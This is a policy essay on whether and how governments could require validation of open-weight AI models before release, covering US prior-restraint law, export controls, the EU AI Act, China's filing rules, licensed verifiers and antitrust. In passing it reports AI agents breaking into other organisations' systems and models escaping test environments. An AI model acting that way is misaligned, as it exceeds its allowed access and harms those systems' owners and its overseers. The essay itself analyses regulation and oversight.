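American courts are more suspicious of rules that prevent speech than of penalties imposed afterwards. They call such rules prior restraints, a term that also covers laws requiring official permission to publish. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close scandalous newspapers, but accepted that the government could block publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices who ruled against the government said they could not find that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

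Evidence about a model is rarely as definite as a troopship's sailing date. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once, which is a good reason to worry, but that would not prove to a judge that releasing the weights would surely cause a particular harm.

In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to temporarily bar a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The Atomic Energy Act expressly authorised such orders, which helped the government's case. No appeals court ever ruled on the order, so it is a weak precedent.

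The Supreme Court has also accepted some systems of advance permission. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must quickly either allow the film or go to court and prove its case, and that the court must decide promptly. Later cases required clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission merely because they dislike a speaker.

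If these rules apply to weights, a system that makes developers wait indefinitely and prove their models safe would probably fail in court. Secret criteria would weaken its case further. The National Security Agency's classified hacking threshold is easier to defend while the review is voluntary, but a developer barred from publishing because of it could reasonably complain that it was never told the rule.

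### Whether weights are speech

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Posting the software on the internet counted as an export, so it required a government licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to each other. It held that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no prompt route to a court. The decision is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

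Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is binding in part of the country, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". The court did not strike down the export rules Junger had challenged, but sent the case back to the lower court to apply an intermediate test for rules aimed at what code does. Under that test, the government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rules may not burden much more speech than necessary.

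People who think weights are speech can build on *Junger*, because researchers exchange weights much as cryptographers exchange source code. They examine the weights, retrain them and publish what they find. It may not matter that weights are only numbers, because the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' prescription records, that creating and sharing information is speech. Developers also choose during training what a model will discuss and how, and these choices resemble an editor's.

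One argument against treating weights as protected speech is that people don't read the 2.8 trillion numbers in Moonshot's model to learn the company's views. The *Bernstein* majority relied on the fact that people write and read source code, and it left open whether object code, the form a machine runs, has the same protection. Weights are closer to object code. Even when code is speech, courts can restrict it because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

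The lack of a human author weakens the claim to copyright in weights and, to a lesser extent, the speech claim, because the First Amendment protects people who publish facts and data that nobody owns. Courts have also been cautious about treating what models produce as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge in Florida declined to do so for a chatbot's output at an early stage of the case.

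A court that followed *Junger* would probably give the release of weights some protection as speech and then ask what the government was trying to prevent. The government could more easily defend a rule aimed at hacking, because breaking into a network is an action, whatever words the model produces along the way. A rule aimed at biological risks would be harder to defend, because the danger often lies in the answers themselves. A rule against models that explain how to grow a pathogen looks like a rule about content, which courts judge far more strictly. A rule limited to weights would also be easier to defend than one covering a complete release, since the source code and technical report are much more clearly speech.

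### Export control

The Commerce Department controls exports of software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rules exclude most "published" material, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for instance on an open website. In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control for the first time, but left out published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

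Encryption was the main exception to this exclusion. From January 2000, anyone could post open encryption source code if they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. They did not have to wait for an answer. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notice requirement for programs that use standard encryption methods.

The same approach could work for weights, and it would be much easier to defend in court than an approval requirement. The government would learn at once where a powerful model was. But a notice on the day of release comes too late for testing, so a useful version would need a few weeks' warning. The encryption precedent is also discouraging for supporters of control. The government stopped requiring approval for open code partly because the same code was available abroad, and open-weight models are now available abroad too.

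The Commerce Department can narrow the exclusion without Congress. In 2020 it did so for computer files that let a machine make the main parts of a gun, and posting such files online can now require an export licence. It could write a similar exception for the weights of models above some threshold. Publishers would have strong grounds to sue, since the exception would recreate the licensing system that Bernstein and Junger challenged.

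Export control works much faster against a closed model. A Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic ran those models as a service, so it could obey by cutting off access. The speech question was also less pressing because the directive restricted the supply of a service rather than the publication of a file.

The department could send a similar directive to an American company that had announced an open-weight release but not yet posted the weights. The company could comply by withholding them, though it could also challenge the directive in court as a prior restraint. After publication, compliance would achieve very little, because people abroad could share their copies without exporting anything from the United States. The government would have to turn to hosts and cloud companies.

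### What Congress could change

Lack of authority is the easiest obstacle to remove. Congress could require tests, give CAISI the money to run them and a permanent legal basis, and end the export exclusion for powerful weights. It could also settle who counts as the developer of a modified version. An express statute would also help the government in court, as it did in the *Progressive* case.

Congress can write a law that is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The safest version would cover only weights above a published capability threshold and give the evaluators a fixed number of weeks. After that, the developer could publish unless the government had gone to court. The government would then have to prove the danger to a judge who could see classified evidence. Of the four forms of validation, this is a duty to be tested, with a court order as the last resort. SAFE would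 probably need few changes to fit this design, but MONITOR would need more because it requires approval for every covered release.

Liability avoids the rule against prior restraint because it penalises a publisher only after harm has occurred. Companies might prefer a short review to liability. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill after it angered safety advocates, who thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

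No law can recall a model's files after people have downloaded them, and an American law has little power over a publisher in China. The US government dropped its case against *The Progressive* in 1979 for a similar reason. A Wisconsin newspaper had printed a letter containing much of the same information, so there was no longer a secret to protect.

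## Release rules in the European Union and China

The bills before Congress would let the US government block a release. The European Union already has binding rules for open-weight models, but developers assess their own models and don't need permission to publish them. In China, companies need the authorities' consent to offer most AI services to the public, but apparently not to publish weights.

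### Basic duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this chapter through its AI Office. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the chapter. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

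A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or make images or video from text. Training a model with one billion weights takes about that much, so almost every well-known language model qualifies.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market, even if the download is free. The provider is the developer who uploads the weights, so a repository such as Hugging Face does not take on these duties by hosting other people's models. Providers outside the EU have the same duties unless they clearly exclude the EU from the release. In that case, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider.

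The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The technical documentation must cover how the provider tested the model, but the Act does not require any particular safety test as part of these basic duties.

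### The open-source exemption

Publishers of free and open-source models are exempt from documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The European Commission says this is because open models help research and economic growth, and because their publishers already provide transparency by releasing the weights with information about architecture and use. Publishers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because releasing weights reveals little about the data.

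The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Act does not require publishers to release training code or detailed information about the data, so its test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's. A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but the Commission allows it to ban uses that would seriously endanger people's safety, security or fundamental rights. The ban may go no further than the risk justifies and must not unfairly single out particular groups. A licence that bans weapons development would fail the Open Source Definition but could satisfy the Commission.

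The publisher would lose the exemption if it charged for the model directly or indirectly, for example by making commercial users pay, requiring everyone to buy support, or offering the model only on its own website with advertisements. It may still offer optional paid support.

The larger Apertus 1.5 model, for example, has 70 billion weights. Xu and colleagues report that its developers trained it on about 2 trillion word fragments in addition to the first version's 15 trillion. At six operations per weight for each fragment, training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 7.1 × 10^24, operations. That is well above the threshold for a general-purpose model but below 10^25, where stricter rules begin, so the licence determines which duties apply. The table shows how the rules would treat the same model under different licence terms.

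| Terms of release | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Anyone may use, change and share the model |
| Apache 2.0 terms plus a ban on weapons development | Probably | The ban addresses a serious risk and applies to everyone |
| Research use only | No | The licence excludes commercial use |
| Separate licence for products with over 700 million monthly users, as for Llama 4 | No | The restriction depends on the number of users |
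| Separate agreement for large hosting businesses, as for Kimi K3 | No | Some commercial uses need extra permission |

Longer lists of forbidden uses are harder to judge. For example, the OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to give medical advice, and a publisher might struggle to show that a complete ban is proportionate to the risk.

The Commission allows publishers to verify users for safety reasons, but it treats a demand for personal data as a form of payment unless the data serves only the model's security. The developers of the real Apertus release collect email addresses and use them partly to send updates. On a strict reading, they could lose the exemption for this even if their use policy is acceptable. They might reply that the model rules cover only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and that two universities and a public computing centre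 are not engaged in one.

Whether the exemption applies makes little difference in this case, because the developers already publish most of what the Act requires. A publisher that loses the exemption has to produce more documents and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative, but it does not have to submit its model for review.

### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law, meets this definition. The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

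The provider must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties add to the basic ones, whatever the licence. The reason for the exemption no longer holds for such models, since publishing the weights can replace some documentation but does not show whether the model is dangerous.

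Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will. Because providers reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The Commission may learn of an open-weight model months before the weights exist. However, the notification mainly contains the estimated number of operations and how the provider calculated it, and this information does not show whether the model will be good at hacking.

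Providers can argue that their model does not belong in the category, but their duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept planned safeguards as an argument, but it will consider evidence that the model is not among the most advanced, a standard it says rises as models improve. The publisher of an open-weight model six months behind the best closed ones could therefore have a reasonable case, even if the model can break into company networks. The American framework may have the same weakness.

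The compute threshold can also miss capable models. If a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the guidelines do not count the computing used to train the stronger model. They count the computing used to generate the outputs, which is usually much less, unless the resulting data is public. A developer could therefore acquire much of the stronger model's ability and stay below 10^25.

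People who modify a model normally become providers themselves only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so the person who does it has none of these duties.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of risk assessment to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign, but those that do not must show in some other way that they comply. The Commission warns that they may also receive more requests for information and access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The first published list of signatories had no Chinese companies.

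Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework stating which risks it will measure and what level it considers acceptable. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before it places its first systemic-risk model on the market. For each model, it must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

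The company normally also has to bring in independent evaluators. It can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must describe the results in a model report and give this to the AI Office by the time of release. If the office agrees, the company can submit the full report up to 15 working days later.

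Özcan and colleagues explain that the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users because publishers of open weights cannot easily monitor misuse. Safeguards must also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to distribute the model. A publisher of open weights therefore cannot rely on trained-in refusals that anyone can remove, and would need something like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss.

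Under these rules, the company decides what risk is acceptable and whether its model meets that standard, and it can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, complains in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that the decision to publish "rests solely on developer judgment". This slightly overstates the case for the EU, where a developer that signs the code has to justify its judgment in writing and can face penalties later. But the centre is right that nobody has set a common threshold. It wants public safety institutes to develop one that requires more evidence for more capable models, and it suggests releasing the riskiest models only to vetted researchers.

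### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

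Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendments took effect on 27 July and made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. They left the basic duties of model providers in place, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists these duties as in force in August. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December. The Act's bans also cover open-source systems.

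The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before the requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

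The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. For an open-weight model, a recall would remove the official download but not the copies people already had.

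The Commission's powers before a release are less clear. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The guidelines partly support this, because they treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run and mention requests for access throughout it. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that the AI Office has no power over an unpublished model until the company offers it to someone in the EU.

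Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office asked both companies for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. If the companies contest the office's authority, the outcome will also affect open-weight publishers, because they fully control their weights only before release.

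### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU regulates the security of ordinary software under a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which requires companies that sell products with digital components to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers had to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities in September 2026, and most of the other duties begin in December 2027. The law does not cover free software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

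The law sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop. The authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules. Stewards do not need approval for each release, and volunteers who only contribute code are not stewards.

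The law also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes. Developers, users or other third parties could use them to have open-source software checked against some or all of the law's security requirements. This suits open-source projects because a company that depends on a component could pay for the check instead of leaving the cost to its unpaid authors. Manufacturers have a reason to pay for it, since they must take care that the free components in their products are secure.

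The law defines software as computer code, so the program that runs an AI model counts as software, but the file of weights probably does not. Such an attestation could show that the program has no known security holes, but not whether the model can help its user attack someone else.

### China's filing system

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer text, images or other AI-generated content to the public in China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements cover most public chatbots.

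For services offered to the public, China's filing system works much like government approval, because companies generally wait for the regulator to accept their filing before they launch. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public on the same day in August 2023, after receiving clearance. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

The first technical standard for the assessment, from February 2024, requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of privacy. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The standard also recommends that companies watch for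 models that could write malware or help make biological weapons, but it does not set a test for either. A national standard followed in November 2025.

Özcan and colleagues point out that the Measures apply to both open and closed models, but focus less on the particular dangers of advanced AI than on matters such as content control. The assessment is also a poor test of a model's weights, because a company can meet the refusal targets partly with filters that run on its own servers and are not included in the download.

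Publishing weights alone does not seem to trigger the filing duty. The Measures exclude organisations that develop generative AI but do not offer a service to the public in China. A laboratory that only publishes weights therefore has a good argument that it is excluded, although officials could disagree. Most Chinese developers also run a chatbot or sell online access, and those services need to be filed even if the weights are free.

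China's rules affect how a model's weights are used after release. Under the 2024 standard, companies building public services on someone else's model were to use one that had already completed filing. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its open-weight model therefore has a commercial reason to file, even if the law does not require it. The standard does not affect users abroad.

Chinese law did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2 in June 2026 or Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 in July. The government could try to restrict such releases by adding the weights of advanced models to its export controls, which have covered some AI technologies since 2020, including the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. It would then have to treat a free upload as an export, as the United States once did with encryption software.

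### What each system can stop before publication

Suppose a developer has finished an open-weight model that can attack company networks and plans to upload it next week. If the model has passed the compute threshold and the developer intends to supply it in the EU, the Commission should have known about it for some time, and the developer should have tested it and judged the risk acceptable. But if the developer judged the risk too leniently or skipped the tests, the procedure does not delay the upload. The Commission would have to intervene on its own initiative, within days, using powers that the developer might dispute.

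In China, the regulator could delay the developer's chatbot until it was satisfied with the answers, but the developer could probably upload the weights in the meantime. Officials could still ask the developer not to publish them. The developer would find such a request hard to refuse, much as OpenAI did when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6, and outsiders might never learn of it.

The EU is better able than China to discover a dangerous open-weight model early, because its rules apply to the model itself and require the developer to look for dangers. China has stronger powers to stop a launch, but it uses them on services that the authorities could shut down later anyway. Neither has a routine procedure for stopping a developer from publishing a model's weights, which cannot be undone.

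## Validation by a consortium or private auditors

A government that wants models tested can license private firms to do the work, or leave it to auditors and industry bodies that developers choose. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would need government accreditation.

### How a licensed verifier would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version of a bill that Trahan has since revised, would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, who would license the verifiers. A June draft, described in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, gave this job to CAISI, with a budget of $100 million a year for all its work.

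An applicant for a verifier's licence would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, methods and staff qualifications. A developer would then hire a licensed verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not have a critical report softened before the government saw it.

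Verifiers would mainly assess the company's procedures, judging whether its safety framework, governance and monitoring keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. The bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The July text does not require a verifier to test every model before release.

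It does treat the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification". A company that had been selling access to a model and then posted its weights would have to publish a new risk report by the day of posting. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, but the company would not have to wait for it. If a verifier decided that a model's new abilities had invalidated its last report, the verifier would have seven days to say so. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the verifier another seven to judge the response.

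If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's deployment. For an open-weight model, these steps would do little good unless the verifier had examined the model before its weights were uploaded.

The verifier's report would neither give the developer a permit nor automatically block a release. The fines, up to $1 million a day, are for offences such as failing to hire a verifier or denying it access. The verifier would get more protection. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

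The main threat to a verifier would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if the verifier departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or fell behind the technology. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the verifier had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate remedy. This would give verifiers good reason to put their doubts in writing.

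Two Californian bills took other approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. This defence would be a strong reason to seek certification, but if the certifier made a mistake, the victim would bear the loss. According to the California State Assembly, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required safeguards before release, subject to third-party auditing, and created a state board to oversee the models.

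MONITOR would combine private verifiers with government approval, so an unfavourable finding could keep a model off the market. In September its sponsor, Schiff, called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said only legislation could make them compulsory for everyone (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

### Who would need one

FRONTIER's July text would divide developers above its computing threshold into three sizes and apply different checks to each. The revenue and spending figures are totals over 36 months.

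| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit and a licensed verifier |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies would need a licensed verifier. Many open-weight publishers would therefore not need one, however capable their models were.

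Third Way's *Check Before Launch* counts licensed verifiers and testing by CAISI among the strongest ways to vet models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers private verifiers because of their specialist expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article, argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet".

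That last argument is too sweeping, since CAISI has already tested dozens of models. Still, nobody has a settled test for catastrophic risk, and several competing verifiers might find better methods than one agency would. But developers would choose their own verifier, and might prefer the most lenient to the most accurate.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The six signatories of the September accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", have promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes this wording from the White House.

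The promise applies to Meta and Nvidia whatever kind of model they release, but not to Amazon, Mistral, Moonshot or Z.ai, which did not sign it.

Even for Meta and Nvidia, the promise does not amount to validation before release. The companies' planned controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", a response to the summer's break-ins. An auditor could check those controls thoroughly without considering what people might do with a model after downloading it. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Meta could therefore publish a model before its audit is finished.

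Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House also announced no way to enforce the accord. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. Illinois's SB 315 partly meets this request by requiring independent third-party audits, which IAPP identifies as the main difference from the laws in California and New York.

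Accounting firms are likely candidates for the new work. By November, Duggan (2026), a partner at Ernst & Young, was already advising company boards on the Accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. These firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, but testing whether a retrained model can break into a network takes different skills. The specialist testers who have those skills often already work for the AI companies.

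### Auditors paid by the companies they check

An auditor has a reason to please a client who can replace it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured this effect in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%.

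The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. Smoke is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch.

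FRONTIER's July text includes part of this remedy. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. For the yearly audits, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary.

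But the developer would still choose its verifier. The market has about five customers, so losing one could ruin a small verifier. Congress could fix this by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to pay for a public register, so a levy would not be a big change.

### What industry bodies do now

No major industry consortium gives a binding verdict on a model before release. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it does not pass or fail their models.

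MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, launched AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark tests a chatbot on thousands of prompts, some of them secret, across twelve categories of harm and gives it one of five grades. A publisher could get a grade before release, but it would mostly reflect how well the chatbot refuses harmful requests, which matters little once the weights are public.

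The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has a framework that ranks model releases by how many of their components are open. One of its projects lets publishers sign model files so that downloaders can check that nobody has altered them. A validation scheme could use a signature to tie a test result to an exact file, though the signature would not show that the model is safe. This would be useful because models can change before release. Mistral trained Large 4 further between preview and release, so test results for the preview might not apply to the released version.

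### Who writes the standard

FRONTIER's July text would require developers' safety frameworks to draw on "widely-accepted" industry practices, among others. Guidance from a body like the Frontier Model Forum could become part of the legal standard even though no government wrote it. The Forum's members have an interest in the outcome, and OpenAI has publicly supported mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI would find it easier to comply with a standard based on its existing practices, though its support for audits may be sincere.

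The danger for open-weight publishers is that closed developers would write their own methods into the standard, such as monitoring every user.

When a US standards association was about to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring, the steel industry recruited 230 people to join and vote it down. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to this tactic. An AI standards body could protect itself from similar tactics by limiting any one industry's share of the votes.

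Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary would have the final say on verifiers' methods. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, lists what the bill leaves to this official, including conflict-of-interest rules and the minimum requirements for assessments. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official, so the standard could change with the administration.

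### Antitrust limits on joint validation

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. AI companies may set up a body to test their models, but they run a greater legal risk if they agree that nobody will publish a model until that body has passed it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had refused to approve its burner after tests influenced by competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. AI companies that jointly refused to host uncertified open-weight models could face the same complaint.

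On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit concerns the pace of development rather than testing, and the filing alone does not show that the claim is sound. But it gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about joint decisions on releases, which would go much further than public statements.

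Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, later asked antitrust experts about such a waiver for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for a testing consortium, because regulators could approve shared test methods and warn against agreements on prices or release dates. Companies that each hire their own auditor run less antitrust risk, since they need not agree on anything with each other.

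### The Manhattan Institute's trade

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed giving AI companies antitrust protection in return for open-weight releases. The leading laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate on security, including against rivals who copy a model by training on its answers. Under the proposal, a laboratory that accepted the protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

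The institute wants to win back developers who now build on Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. It argues that American open releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete to offer the same model, which would push prices towards the cost of computing.

The proposal reverses the usual incentive to pass an audit. Leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of copying, so some might be pleased to fail the evaluation if they could keep their weights private and retain the antitrust protection. A workable version would need an evaluator that the laboratory did not choose, a rule that repeated failures end the protection, and freedom for the evaluator to miss a scheduled release date without penalty.

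The offer may not be generous enough either. If most of the experts who answered the Chamber are right that companies don't need an exemption, a laboratory would be giving up valuable weights for protection it largely doesn't need. The scheme would also not cover publishers that didn't want the protection, so Moonshot could continue to release its models without an evaluation.

### Who would pay for a volunteer project's audit

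FRONTIER's July text avoids this problem by exempting small developers from audits. A rule based on capability could not exempt them as easily, because a volunteer group with no revenue might fine-tune a powerful model into a dangerous one.

Running the tests need not cost much. UK AISI puts the cost of a full-length attempt by GLM-5.2 on a simulated network at $46, so ten attempts would cost $460. Employing experts to design the tests and interpret the results costs far more, as does a worst-case study like OpenAI's.

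A company that planned to use the model could pay for validation, but it might then expect a say in when the project publishes. A levy on large developers would avoid this, but they would probably object to funding the approval of free competitors. Public evaluators already test some models at their own expense, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If Congress extended a validation duty to volunteers, it would probably have to offer them free testing at CAISI or pay a private verifier for them.

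## What a validation duty would change for licences, modified models and hosts

A validation duty would apply to models that mostly have permissive copyright licences. Congress could impose the duty without changing those licences, because a publisher cannot give permission on the government's behalf. Apache 2.0, for example, gives people permission under the publisher's copyright and patents.

### A duty in a statute

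Export law already works alongside open licences in this way. An open licence does not exempt anyone from the US export rules, summarised in the Linux Foundation's *US Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, and the rules do not conflict with the licence. Sundaram (2007), in *USA export restrictions and GPL*, reports that the Free Software Foundation confirmed this for the GPL. The developers of GnuPG, a free encryption program, warn in *Legal Issues* that using it may be unlawful in some countries, but they leave those countries to enforce their own laws.

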